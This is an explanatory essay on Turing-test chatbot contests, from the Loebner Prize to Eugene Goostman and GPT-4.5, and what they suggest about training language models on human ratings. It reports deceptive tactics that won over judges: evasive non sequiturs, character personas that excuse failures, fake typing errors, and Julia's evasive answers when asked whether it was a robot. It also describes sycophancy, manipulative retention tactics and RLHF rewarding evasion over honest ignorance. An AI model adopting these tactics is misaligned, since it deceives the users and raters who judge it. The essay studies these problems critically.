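# What chatbot contests judged on humanlikeness show about training AI for human approval

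## How the contests worked and how models are trained on ratings

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. In the usual format, judges typed messages to hidden partners, some of them programs and some human, and the prize went to the program they found most like a person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. The contests and RLHF share almost no technology, but both reward programs based on how people judge their replies, and the contests left nearly three decades of transcripts and builders' accounts of which ways of talking win judges over. How well that record predicts the behaviour of models trained on approval depends a good deal on the details of each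 set-up.

### The imitation game and the Loebner Prize

The contests go back to a thought experiment in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

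In Turing's sample dialogue, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet, saying it is no good at poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give, so a machine would do well by resembling a person, weaknesses included, and would get no special credit for a correct sum.

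Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Contest organisers later used this forecast to treat fooling 30 per cent of judges as the pass mark. That reading is generous, because the test Turing described compares the interrogator's errors with those made when both players are human, and the 70 per cent was only his guess at how far machines would have got by 2000.

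The game became a public competition after Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered to pay for the prizes. He required a contest every year and a prize at every contest, however weak the programs. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at the first contest, gives the fullest account of that contest's rules. The prize committee, headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, spent almost two years on them. It recognised early that no program of the day had a chance in Turing's open conversation, so it restricted the conversation in two ways.

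The first restriction limited each entrant (a competing program) to one topic, which its builder had picked in advance. The programs' topics ranged from dry martinis to second-grade school. Each confederate, a human who takes part as a hidden partner and tries to be recognised as human, also kept to one topic. The second restriction required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The referees tried to define that phrase by imagining a conversation with a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By this standard, judges could ask whether Washington has any zoos but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket, even though that kind of question trips up programs.

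The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. The committee had recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and it had planned to use six programs and four confederates as the hidden partners. Three of the computers meant for the confederates failed to connect to the judges' room. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates. It also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines.

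Each judge then filled in a form, ranking all eight partners from least to most human and drawing a single line across the ranking to separate the supposed machines from the supposed humans. The judges knew that at least two partners were human and at least two were programs. Only the ranking counted towards the prize, and the line was for information. Shieber writes that the highest average rank won, while Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, says the median was used.

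On average the judges ranked both confederates above all six programs, but some judges misplaced the line between human and machine. The ten judges gave sixty verdicts on programs, and eight of those were "human", including five for the winner, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges also put a confederate, Cynthia Clay, on the machine side. She talked about Shakespeare, and at least one judge reasoned that no human could know that much about him.

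Shieber noticed that the missing confederates had distorted the scoring. Only two humans were left, and judges were told to name at least two, so a judge who mistook a confederate for a machine had to call a program human. Robert Epstein, the contest's organiser, replied that the instructions could have forced this error in only two cases, and Shieber's own estimate was one or two. By either count, the instructions did not force at least six of the judges' eight mistakes.

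The ranking mattered more to a builder than the line between human and machine, because a program could win the prize without passing for human. It only had to seem somewhat more human to the judges than five other programs did, in seven minutes, under rules that barred the most revealing questions.

The format kept changing, and other contests borrowed from it or reacted against it:

- 1991 to 1994: the Loebner Prize kept its restricted topics. Only three programs entered in the second year.
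- 1995: the organisers opened the conversation to any subject. Judges could now ask trick questions or type gibberish, and all of them worked in or around the computer industry. The programs did considerably worse than in earlier years, as Hutchens reports.
- 2008: judges talked for five minutes with a program and a person side by side. The best program fooled 3 of 12, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*, whose author was a confederate the following year.
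- 2014: the University of Reading ran a separate contest at the Royal Society in London, with thirty judges, five programs and five-minute paired conversations. Eugene Goostman, a program in the character of a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33 per cent of the judges, and the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) declared the test passed for the first time. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* gives the same result, 10 judges of 30, and reports that experts rejected the claim.
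- 2014 to 2018: the Loebner Prize met at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. Four judges held 25-minute conversations, and an outright win meant fooling at least half of them, as the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* describes. No program managed it.
- 2018: in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, independent judges scored each conversation on a five-point scale. The winning program averaged 3.1 and kept people talking for just under ten minutes.
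- 2025: Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, went back to Turing's three-party form. Participants spent five minutes with a person and a program at once and then chose the human. They chose the language model GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases when its instructions told it to adopt a humanlike persona, an invented character that a program presents as itself.

The last Loebner Prize was held in Swansea from 12 to 15 September 2019, in a much-changed format. AISB, the artificial intelligence society that had run the prize since 2014, exhibited seventeen programs to more than 300 visitors (AISB 2019). The public judged the programs, and there were no confederates. Loebner had died in 2016, and the funding had ended. In a forum post, *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)*, the organiser called the traditional format unsustainable because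 Bletchley Park drew too few members of the public to attract a sponsor. By November 2020, the BBC's *Robot Bores* was describing the prize as defunct.

### Training on ratings

After its first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has had only this first stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training, which include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

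*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method that most later accounts start from. The OpenAI team applied it to GPT-3, an earlier language model, with the help of 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test.

1. The contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. About 13,000 requests went into this training.
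2. The model produces several answers to the same request. Raters, the people whose verdicts feed the training, put the answers in order of preference. This covered about 33,000 requests.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from those rankings. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out one number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers, so that it predicts how raters would judge an answer they have never seen.
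4. The language model answers some 31,000 further requests with no person looking on. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model, train a new reward model and go round again.

Ordinary users also rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings record only whether a user liked one answer, without comparing it to another. Direct preference optimization, another common method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

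The training greatly increased approval. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred the trained one about 85 per cent of the time. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred the trained model at about the same rate, so it had not just learned the particular tastes of the 40 people who supplied the data.

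The trained models also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent of the time against 41) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Approval and quality rose together here, which is the main reason for using the method. But Ouyang and colleagues also found that the models gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and sometimes failed to notice a false premise in a request. They claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in some wider sense.

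Human ratings are now one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside two other kinds of reinforcement learning. One uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem against a known solution or a test. The other uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model grades the answer on each criterion and combines the grades into one score.

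Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model, rather than a human rater, picks the better of two answers. In Constitutional AI, the model chooses according to a written set of principles. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both as extensions of RLHF.

Different training signals suit different tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models built on preferences as widely usable but opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check. Its own method combines kinds of signal, as do several other recent methods. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks with no automatic check. Lambert adds that preference training is largely about style, along with tastes that are hard to quantify.

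The contests can be expected to predict less about training on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. A proof that fails a proof checker gets no credit for its tone. Advice, comments on someone's writing and ordinary conversation can't be checked this way, so their score still depends on a person's impression or a model's estimate of it.

### What a verdict stands in for

A rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that is harder to measure. In 1991 the judges' verdicts were a proxy for intelligence in conversation, and Clay's case shows that a proxy can fail to reflect the quality it stands in for. Her knowledge of Shakespeare was a sign of intelligence, but she lost at least one judge's vote because of it.

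Two other terms describe ways a model can score well on the proxy while serving the user badly. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a user asks whether a clumsy short story is ready for a publisher, the model says it is, and the pleased user presses thumbs-up.

Manipulation is influencing a person's beliefs, choices or ratings by means that bypass or exploit their judgment. A chatbot manipulates a user if it responds to their goodbye with a made-up story about being lonely, so that they stay. An answer can be both sycophantic and manipulative, and neither definition requires that a person or the chatbot intended the effect.

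Both contest builders and RLHF change a chatbot until people judge it more favorably. Loebner Prize builders made these changes by hand between one year's contest and the next, and an entrant in 1991 had ten judges' forms to learn from. In RLHF, an algorithm makes many small adjustments using scores from a reward model, which condenses comparisons on tens of thousands of requests. A builder who added a trick knew it was a trick, but the algorithm uses only the score, so it cannot distinguish a reply that scored well because it was right from one that did so because it was pleasing.

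## Dodging questions and playing characters who are excused for it

A program can keep a conversation going without understanding it. Most of the early Loebner entrants did this with methods from the 1960s and 1970s, and the judges' forms show roughly how well each method worked.

### ELIZA and PARRY

ELIZA is a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, gives it the part of a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who listened to patients and handed their statements back to them as questions. For many remarks the program needs only four steps:

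1. It searches the remark for a word on its list, such as "my" or "mother".
2. It cuts out the phrase around that word.
3. It swaps the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you".
4. It returns the result, often inside a ready-made question.

Hutchens reprints an example of Weizenbaum's in which a young woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. The program replies "Your boyfriend made you come here", and she goes on to explain. When she mentions her mother, it asks to hear more about her family. If a remark contains none of the keywords it looks for, a program of this kind can use a canned reply that would suit almost anything. Shieber notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this last resort "parrying".

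A program that replies with a question takes its turn without committing to any fact, and leaves the other person to supply both the next piece of content and the meaning of the question. The woman begins by typing that men are all alike, and the program answers "In what way", which is a good question only because she has a similarity in mind.

The pronoun swap is easy to program in English because words change form very little and their order is fairly fixed, so a few lines of code are enough. Eugene Demchenko and Vladimir Veselov, two of the builders of the contest program Eugene Goostman, explain this in a chapter of Epstein, Roberts and Beber's collection *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009). In Russian, the same trick would require the whole vocabulary with all its endings, or between one and three million forms in an ordinary electronic dictionary. A program with the same abilities would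 therefore seem to think better in one language than in another, and Demchenko and Veselov conclude that holding a conversation has little to do with thinking.

In 1991 the Loebner Prize organisers used ELIZA to screen people who had applied to be judges. The applicants knew that the event was a version of Turing's test. They chatted for a few minutes with the program on a laptop that wasn't cabled to anything, and the interviewers then asked whether they had been talking to a person or a computer. More than half said a person, according to Seibel's *Turing Test, Etc* (1992).

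The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby took the idea further with PARRY, a program that plays a paranoid patient. Unlike ELIZA, it tracks the conversation and a simulated mood, and its answers change if the interviewer provokes it. In the interview that Hutchens reproduces, PARRY gives its name as Pat Smith and its age as 28, complains that people get on its nerves, and soon asks whether the doctor knows anything about bookies. The question leads into a prepared complaint about a bookie who didn't pay up.

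In 1972, Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. The usual explanation, which Shieber and Hutchens both repeat, is that paranoid patients are often unresponsive and prone to non sequiturs. When PARRY failed to understand a question, it looked like a symptom. The psychiatrists were also comparing PARRY with people who answered badly themselves, which is a much easier test for a program than being compared with a cooperative adult.

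Weizenbaum answered with a parody. He announced a computer model of infantile autism that responded just as a patient would, "that is, not at all", and that could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The parody relies on a crude idea of autism, but its objection is sound. If the person being imitated gives no useful answers, matching their behaviour is no evidence that anything is going on inside the machine.

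The therapist's role has a similar advantage, even when the other person complains. Education Week (1993) printed part of a contest conversation about a bad marriage, in which the judge tells the hidden partner that it isn't listening. The partner replies, "What makes you feel I'm not paying attention?" When the judge objects that it has offered no solutions, the partner says it is only there to "sometimes uncover ideas for you to consider". Counsellors do talk this way, though the same replies would be maddening from a friend.

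Colby and Peter Colby entered the 1991 contest with a program on problems in romantic relationships. It came second among the six programs, and two of the ten judges took it for a person.

### PC Therapist and "whimsical conversation"

The winner that year was PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, a computer consultant who ran a small software company in Queens. Discover (1992) reports that he had the idea in 1986 while playing with ELIZA, which he found repetitive and boring. He spent five years writing his own version and sold it as a program people could vent to. It held thousands of quotations and one-liners.

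Accounts differ on how it worked. Discover describes a program that diagrams each sentence and works out the meaning of ambiguous words from the words around them. Hutchens could find no published description and judged from the transcripts that it was probably just a descendant of ELIZA. The transcripts support him. In reply after reply, the program gives either a stored line that matches one of the judge's words or the judge's own sentence with the pronouns swapped, then asks a question to keep the judge talking.

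Most of the other builders had chosen topics such as burgundy or dry martinis, which a judge could ask factual questions about. Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", which is a way of talking and has no facts to get wrong.

Judge 10's conversation with the program, which Shieber quotes, shows how this worked. The judge typed that it had been a long day, that the weather was unpleasant, and that a joke might lift the clouds. The reply arrived 79 seconds later and began, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." This was a stored quip, triggered by the word "weather" or "clouds". The program then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". It had formed this question by adding the judge's second sentence, with the pronouns changed, to a stock opening. The reply ended with a long groan.

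The judge took this for teasing and wrote, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" Weintraub's rules didn't handle the "aren't you" at the end, so the program asked, with several typing errors, whether the judge would prefer it not to be true that the program was trying to make this difficult "for you aren't you". It then repeated the judge's next sentence in full and added, "I am, therfore I compute".

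That would have been enough to identify most partners as programs. Yet Judge 10 classified the program as human and ranked it above both real people, according to Epstein's account in the collection by Epstein and colleagues. The form doesn't record why, but the judge's complaint suggests a reason, because someone who is being difficult on purpose has understood the question.

Judge 6 had a similar conversation. The judge made a remark about the whimsy of poets, and the program repeated it almost word for word. When the judge asked whether it was doing so "just for laughs", the program apologised for sometimes repeating itself and blamed a lost electronic organiser. This was a good recovery, but Judge 6 still classed the program as a machine.

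Shieber called Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse". The builder gives the program a character who is expected to misunderstand, so no reply counts as a failure. The program on dry martinis failed on its own subject when it couldn't tell a judge what gin is made of, but PC Therapist was, in Shieber's words, "operating as advertised" when it produced nonsense. Its occasional apt replies still counted in its favour. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and exploited it elegantly, and that he deserved to win.

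Epstein gave much the same explanation, writing that people allow jesters to be irrelevant, as they do young children and absent-minded professors. He also attributed the win to PC Therapist imitating human typing far better than its rivals did, and a single contest isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The whimsical label can't fully explain the results. Audience members watched the same conversations on large screens and, unlike the judges, could talk to one another. Only five of the 77 who handed in forms took PC Therapist for a person, but as a group they ranked it third of the eight partners, as the judges did. Its manner made it seem the most human of the programs even to people who knew it was a program.

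The following year the committee favoured programs with a clear subject. Shieber adds in a postscript that Weintraub entered under the topic "men vs. women" and won again. By 1996 he had four wins, including one in the open contest of 1995. So the non sequiturs kept working, at least against other weak programs, even without a topic label that excused them.

### Thomas Whalen's night cleaner

Thomas Whalen, a Canadian researcher who won the contest in 1994, built information systems that answered the public's questions. He collected the questions people asked and wrote an answer to each. The program matched a question to its answer by the words that different phrasings had in common. People asked a small range of questions. When he built a system about his own research group, 70 per cent of users began with some version of "How many people are in the group?", which a program could answer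 by looking for "how", "many" and "people".

The open conversation of 1995 took that advantage away. Whalen responded by inventing a character who would have little to say about most things. The character cleaned a university building and was "only marginally literate", so he read no books or newspapers. He worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. Whalen also gave him a story about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio from a laboratory. Whalen hoped judges would ask about it and had answers ready.

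The transcript in Hutchens's paper shows how the persona could hide a mistake. The program complained of a sick stomach and trouble at work, and the judge asked, "are you taking pepto?" (an indigestion remedy). The program replied that it had never stolen anything in its life. It had apparently matched "taking" with theft, but a worried man under suspicion might well misread the question the same way.

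A little later the judge asked about a rude remark the program had made, and the program had no prepared reply. It gave five replies in a row like "Huh?" and "Beats me", including when the judge asked where it did its cleaning and whose office it cleaned. Then the judge asked where it worked, and it named the building. A person who could answer that question could have answered the other two.

Whalen's program finished behind PC Therapist. Hutchens summarises what he took from the defeat:

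- Judges did not tolerate "I don't know" and were more comfortable with a non sequitur.
- They were reluctant to take up topics that the program offered and preferred to bring up their own.
- They agreed that his program had the best-defined personality, but they gave it no credit for intelligence on that account.

Whalen attributed his loss to his refusal to use non sequiturs, at which Weintraub's program excelled. Nobody tested this explanation by running Whalen's program with and without them.

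The 1991 transcripts are consistent with this. In one of them, a program playing a second grader answered "I don't know" when a judge asked what it studied at school, what it liked about school, and what it knew most about. Rose-Ann San Martino, another judge, told Seibel that this program was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program". She said the two biggest giveaways were repeating answers and failing to answer the question. PC Therapist did both, but she felt it had a personality and was a little sad to learn it wasn't a person.

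One likely reason is that "I don't know" is a very odd answer from a child who has just been asked about school. A non sequitur has more possible explanations, since the partner may have misread the question, be joking, or want to change the subject. A judge who looks for a connection will often find one, which Shieber compares to seeing ships in clouds.

Raters may share this preference. If they score an honest "I don't know" lower than a fluent reply that doesn't answer the question, reinforcement learning from human feedback will make a model less likely to admit ignorance.

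### Less evidence and a lower standard

Dodging a question and playing a character both protect a weak program, but they do it in different ways. A careful judge would ask how likely a person is to give a particular reply and how likely a program is to give it, and then adjust:

odds of a person after the reply = odds before × (chance that a person would give this reply ÷ chance that a program would give it)

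An evasive reply such as "Tell me more" is about as likely from a person as from a program, so the judge learns almost nothing from it and keeps whatever opinion they had before. This helps a program when the judge starts out believing it is human, as San Martino did when she assumed that partners were "human until proven computer". It doesn't help with a judge who starts from the opposite assumption, because it gives them no reason to change their mind.

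A persona changes how often a judge expects a human to fail a question. Suppose a judge thinks that one adult in fifty would fail a simple question, and that half of programs would. A failed answer then divides the odds that the partner is human by 25. If the partner claims to be seven years old, and the judge expects one child in four to fail, the same answer only halves the odds, because the judge is now comparing it with what a small child might say.

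Silence is the most extreme kind of evasion. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised Turing tests for the University of Reading, examined it in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game* (2017). They collected transcripts from practical tests in which a hidden partner sent nothing, and in each case the judge could not pick out the machine. The formula would predict this, since a crashed program looks exactly like a person with a broken connection.

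Warwick and Shah raised the possibility that a machine could pass the test by staying silent. This could work only if the test counted a judge's uncertainty in the machine's favour, because failing to identify a machine is different from believing that it is human. In a ranking like the one used in 1991, judges would have had no reason to place a silent program above one that told jokes.

In a paired test, the program's result also depends on the person it competes with. Warwick and Shah's article for the website OpenMind includes conversations in which interrogators were sure that a human partner was a machine. A program that reveals little about itself can benefit from such a mistake without doing anything convincing.

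### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman had many ways to dodge questions and a persona that excused them. The program played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who wrote English as a second language. His nationality accounted for his strange grammar and for the questions he seemed to misunderstand. Veselov said in 2014 that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

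Demchenko and Veselov had described the effect of such characters on judges some years earlier, in their chapter for Epstein and colleagues. Judges who met a program playing a child or a struggling foreigner usually fell into two groups. Some feared they might be talking to a child or to someone with a mental illness, so they tried not to confuse their partner and were reluctant to give it a low mark. Others lost patience with the inane conversation, and one asked a program playing a little girl whether her mother was a hooker.

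The persona leads the considerate judges to forgive bad answers and to avoid the hard questions that would have produced more of them. Demchenko and Veselov thought such programs were quite a promising way to win the Loebner Prize, but "much closer to 'natural stupidity' than to 'artificial intelligence'".

In the 2008 Loebner final, Eugene Goostman deceived one of the 12 judges. In 2014 it convinced 10 of 30, which the University of Reading announced as a pass.

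Two thirds of the judges did not take the program for a person, and two fewer votes would have put it below the 30 per cent mark. With only thirty judges, a result of 33 per cent is compatible with a true success rate of about 19 to 51 per cent, using a standard 95 per cent interval.

The larger argument was about the boy the program played. Critics objected that a judge who excuses poor English and ignorance in a foreign teenager has found the program no worse than one particular person who is hard to talk to, which doesn't make it as capable as people generally are. In the organisers' defence, Warwick stressed that the conversations were unrestricted, so no rule protected the program from awkward subjects as the 1991 rules had. Turing's own sample player also got out of writing a sonnet by saying it was no good at poetry, and Turing never required a machine to imitate an articulate adult.

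The critics have the stronger argument, at least if the verdict is meant to measure intelligence. The persona could have raised the program's score without making it any better at following a conversation. The contest didn't include the same program without the boy's age and nationality, so nobody can say how many of the ten votes were due to them. In 2025, researchers made that kind of comparison by testing GPT-4.5 with and without instructions to adopt a persona.

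### Where the tactics fail

At the press conference after the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later in the conversation. When Shieber pointed out that the rule against "trickery or guile" forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule.

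Repetition exposes a program so effectively because each evasion is plausible only once or twice. A person might say "I really can't say" twice, but few people would answer two questions in a row with exactly the same words, as the program on dry martinis did with "I REALLY CAN'T SAY. OH WELL." Whalen reduced the problem by arranging alternative answers in a loop, so that a repeated question brought up the next one. This was especially useful for the various ways of saying "I don't know", but it only delayed the judge from seeing a pattern.

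Follow-up questions work for a different reason. A dodge fits only the question before it, so it stops making sense when the judge asks what it meant. In a transcript of the 2008 Loebner final (University of Reading, 2008), one judge opened by asking, "if we shake hands, whose hand are you holding?" The partner answered that with some déjà vu they would know. The judge asked whether it remembered its previous conversations, and when it said it didn't remember a single thing, the judge asked what it had meant by déjà vu. Either reply might pass for banter on its own, but the two make no sense together.

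Builders had some defences against this. Demchenko and Veselov advised storing the current topic. If a judge typed "I live in Princeton" and then asked what that meant, the program could reply "Tell me more about Princeton". They warned that a program using this trick could recall only the last topic. The trick also doesn't help a partner who wants a particular piece of information. When Discover interviewed PC Therapist after its win and asked how it felt to be the most human computer on the planet, the program typed the whole question back. The reporter asked twice more and never got an answer.

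A persona fails when the judge asks about things the character ought to know. A seven-year-old can be excused for knowing nothing about politics, but she should know what happens at school. In 1991 a judge asked the second-grader what kind of gymnastics she did, and the program replied, "As I said – I don't know." The judge wrote, "I thought you were a gymnast", and got the answer "Learning is fun." Every detail that makes a character more believable also gives the judge something to ask about. Demchenko and Veselov thought it was almost impossible to write a complete life story for a program, so they fell back on vague answers to everyday questions.

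Evasion does worst when someone scores each answer separately. The organisers of the 2018 Loebner Prize chose the finalists by asking every program the same questions and scoring each reply. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives the scores for a program called Aidan. When asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, Aidan replied "really, tell me more" and scored 0. It also scored 0 for replying "ok, i'm with you" when asked which languages it could use. It scored 2 for replying "not that i know of" when asked whether it had met the questioner before. That reply was just as noncommittal as the others, but it answered the question.

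## Seeming human by manner: typing errors, jokes, rudeness and flattery

In January 1952, Turing took part in a BBC radio discussion about whether calculating machines could think. He said that a machine taking his test would be allowed tricks to make it seem more like a man, such as pausing before it answered or making spelling mistakes. These tricks take advantage of an interrogator's expectation that a computer will reply instantly and spell perfectly, but they don't improve its answers.

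Judges expected computers to be literal and polite, so a silly joke or an insult could make a program seem more human. Other programs won people's affection by paying attention to them, flirting, or agreeing with whatever they typed. The transcripts and the builders' accounts provide much weaker evidence that flattery helped win contests than that jokes and rudeness did, despite flattery's reputation for winning.

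### People who seemed like machines

A judge who sees a pun has to guess how often people make such puns and how often programs do, and most early judges knew little about programs. If a judge believes that one person in twenty would make the pun but only one program in two hundred, the pun multiplies the judge's odds that the partner is human by ten. But if the builder has written in enough puns that the program makes them as often as people do, the judge's odds should not have changed.

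The same kind of wrong guess counted against a real person, Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast in the 1991 contest. She had answered the newspaper advertisement for helpers, and her interviewers made her a confederate when they found out how much she knew. Seibel, who interviewed her, writes that she didn't worry about being judged on her humanity and looked forward to talking about Shakespeare for three hours. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to keep herself interested. She warned judges that it was bad luck to name "the Scottish play" and told them that the "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches made her sound "snaky".

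One judge asked her why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". According to Shieber, the referees behind her worried whether the question was on her topic. She typed "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. No program in the contest could have responded like this.

Accounts differ on how many judges took her for a machine. Shieber says three, as does Zimmer (1992) in his report for Discover. Seibel says two, as does Robert Epstein, the organiser, in a letter that Shieber quotes. The judge who found her too knowledgeable to be human was picturing a computer as a store of facts, although the programs of 1991 contained very little knowledge. Seibel writes that she was rated "the most human" of all the partners, but Shieber writes that this rating went to Lisette Gozo, the confederate who talked about women's clothing.

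In 2008 a judge mistook a human partner for a program for the opposite reason. *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* (Lafsky, 2009) describes a judge from the London Times who asked a hidden partner about Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president. The partner, a French librarian, had never heard of her, and the judge decided the librarian was the program. Earlier in the conversation, the librarian had answered a question with "What do you think?", and the judge had replied that a computer would say just that.

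People could score very low. In another Loebner contest, with two humans and eight programs, the judges ranked one of the humans, Robby Garner, eighth of the ten, LA Weekly reported. The other human came first, so six programs beat Garner. He had built contest programs himself, but knowing how they worked evidently didn't help him seem different from them.

### Typing like a person

In 1991 the judges' screens showed each message keystroke by keystroke, so builders could imitate human typing as well as human wording. Weintraub programmed PC Therapist to type a wrong letter now and then, back up and correct it while the judge watched. Seibel writes that several programs did this, some badly. One made an error, backed up, and typed the correction ten times faster than any person could.

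PC Therapist's pace was more believable. In Shieber's excerpts from the transcripts, the program took 61, 79 and 85 seconds to reply to a judge's message. The reply that took 61 seconds is about 245 characters long, which is four characters a second, roughly the speed of a competent typist. The transcripts don't show how much of the wait was deliberate.

The value of these tricks depended on whether judges could watch a reply being typed. At the December 1993 contest, which Education Week (1994) covered, each reply appeared all at once, so judges couldn't see any hesitation between keystrokes. In 1997 they could again watch the words being typed. UBC News's *"Julie" vies for title of Most Human Computer* describes an entrant that varied its typing speed to seem like a teenager struggling with the keyboard. Julie lost to a program called Catherine. The heading of the University of Reading's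 *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) records that the software for the 2008 contest sent whole messages. A program could still wait before answering or leave a word misspelled, but judges couldn't see it correct a mistake.

Shieber dismissed random typing errors as a trick that the 1991 rules happened to reward. Epstein thought PC Therapist's typing had helped it win. No contest ran the same program with and without the errors, so their effect is unknown. Misspellings didn't guarantee that a person would seem human. One confederate in 1993 typed "wether" and "decieving", and five of the eight judges still mistook this person for a program.

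Better evidence about speed comes from Julia, a program that made no attempt to slow down. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for MUDs, text-based game worlds that many people share over a network. According to Foner (1993, *Introduction*), Julia connected to a game just as a human player would. It gave directions, passed on messages, kept track of who had been around and made small talk. Mauldin also entered it for the Loebner Prize.

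In July 1992, a player spent thirteen days trying to seduce the chatbot Julia. Mauldin calls him Barry to protect him. Foner's *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* (1993) reprints about half of the log. Barry asked Julia four times how it answered so fast, and it had no reply prepared. It answered "So?" once, apologised twice that its map didn't seem to work, and blamed premenstrual syndrome once, which Barry politely accepted. On the last day he asked the other players how Julia could type so quickly, and one told him twice that it was all macros (stored commands). He had also noticed that Julia kept repeating itself.

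Experienced players could often spot a program without talking to it. When a game's server crashed and restarted, programs usually reconnected before people did, so they had the longest connection times and appeared at the end of the list of players. In one list that Foner prints, Julia had been connected for almost four days and idle for seven seconds. The method sometimes mistook a person for a program. A human friend of Foner's appeared in the same place on another list because his software reconnected him automatically.

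Julia also disguised its failures as ordinary equipment problems. When it couldn't interpret a sentence, it might reply, "Could you say that again, it scrolled off my screen." Foner's *A peek at Julia's implementation* (1993) shows part of the code that handled questions about what Julia was. The fragment contains 24 patterns for remarks such as "are you a robot", and any match produced an evasive answer picked more or less at random. When Foner repeatedly asked who had written Julia, it replied "Why do you ask?", then "I don't remember", then "That information is restricted", and the fourth time it gave Mauldin's nickname.

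Some of Julia's useful habits were a handicap in the contest. When a Loebner judge once asked its age, it truthfully answered one year and ten months, which Mauldin called a real giveaway. He then added a "contest mode", in which Julia gave its age as 21 and a half and withheld some of its fast, accurate answers. He explained that Julia was designed to be helpful, so outside the contest it sometimes had to give up seeming human.

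Foner interviewed Lara, a new player who didn't yet know that Julia was a program. Julia talked about hockey whenever it had no better reply, because hockey had been its contest topic. Lara took it for a dull human with poor social skills, tried to be sympathetic, and then began to avoid it. If she had known it was a program, she might have discovered what it was good at.

A machine's errors must resemble human ones if they are to help it pass, as the program with the superhuman correction speed showed. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, makes the general argument using spelling as his example. Ordinary people don't spell perfectly, so a machine must make the kinds of spelling mistakes they make to pass for one of them. Kabbach thought language models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass because their makers want them to give correct answers, though he allowed that someone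 could train them differently. GPT-4.5 needed only written instructions about persona and style to pass in Jones and Bergen's test.

### Jokes

Weintraub had filled PC Therapist with quips, such as one about a Florida estate agent whose good news was that "they found land on my property". Zimmer thought the program's flaky, vaguely poetic talk had captivated the judges overall, though one judge told it that they had found Pac-Man more intellectually exciting.

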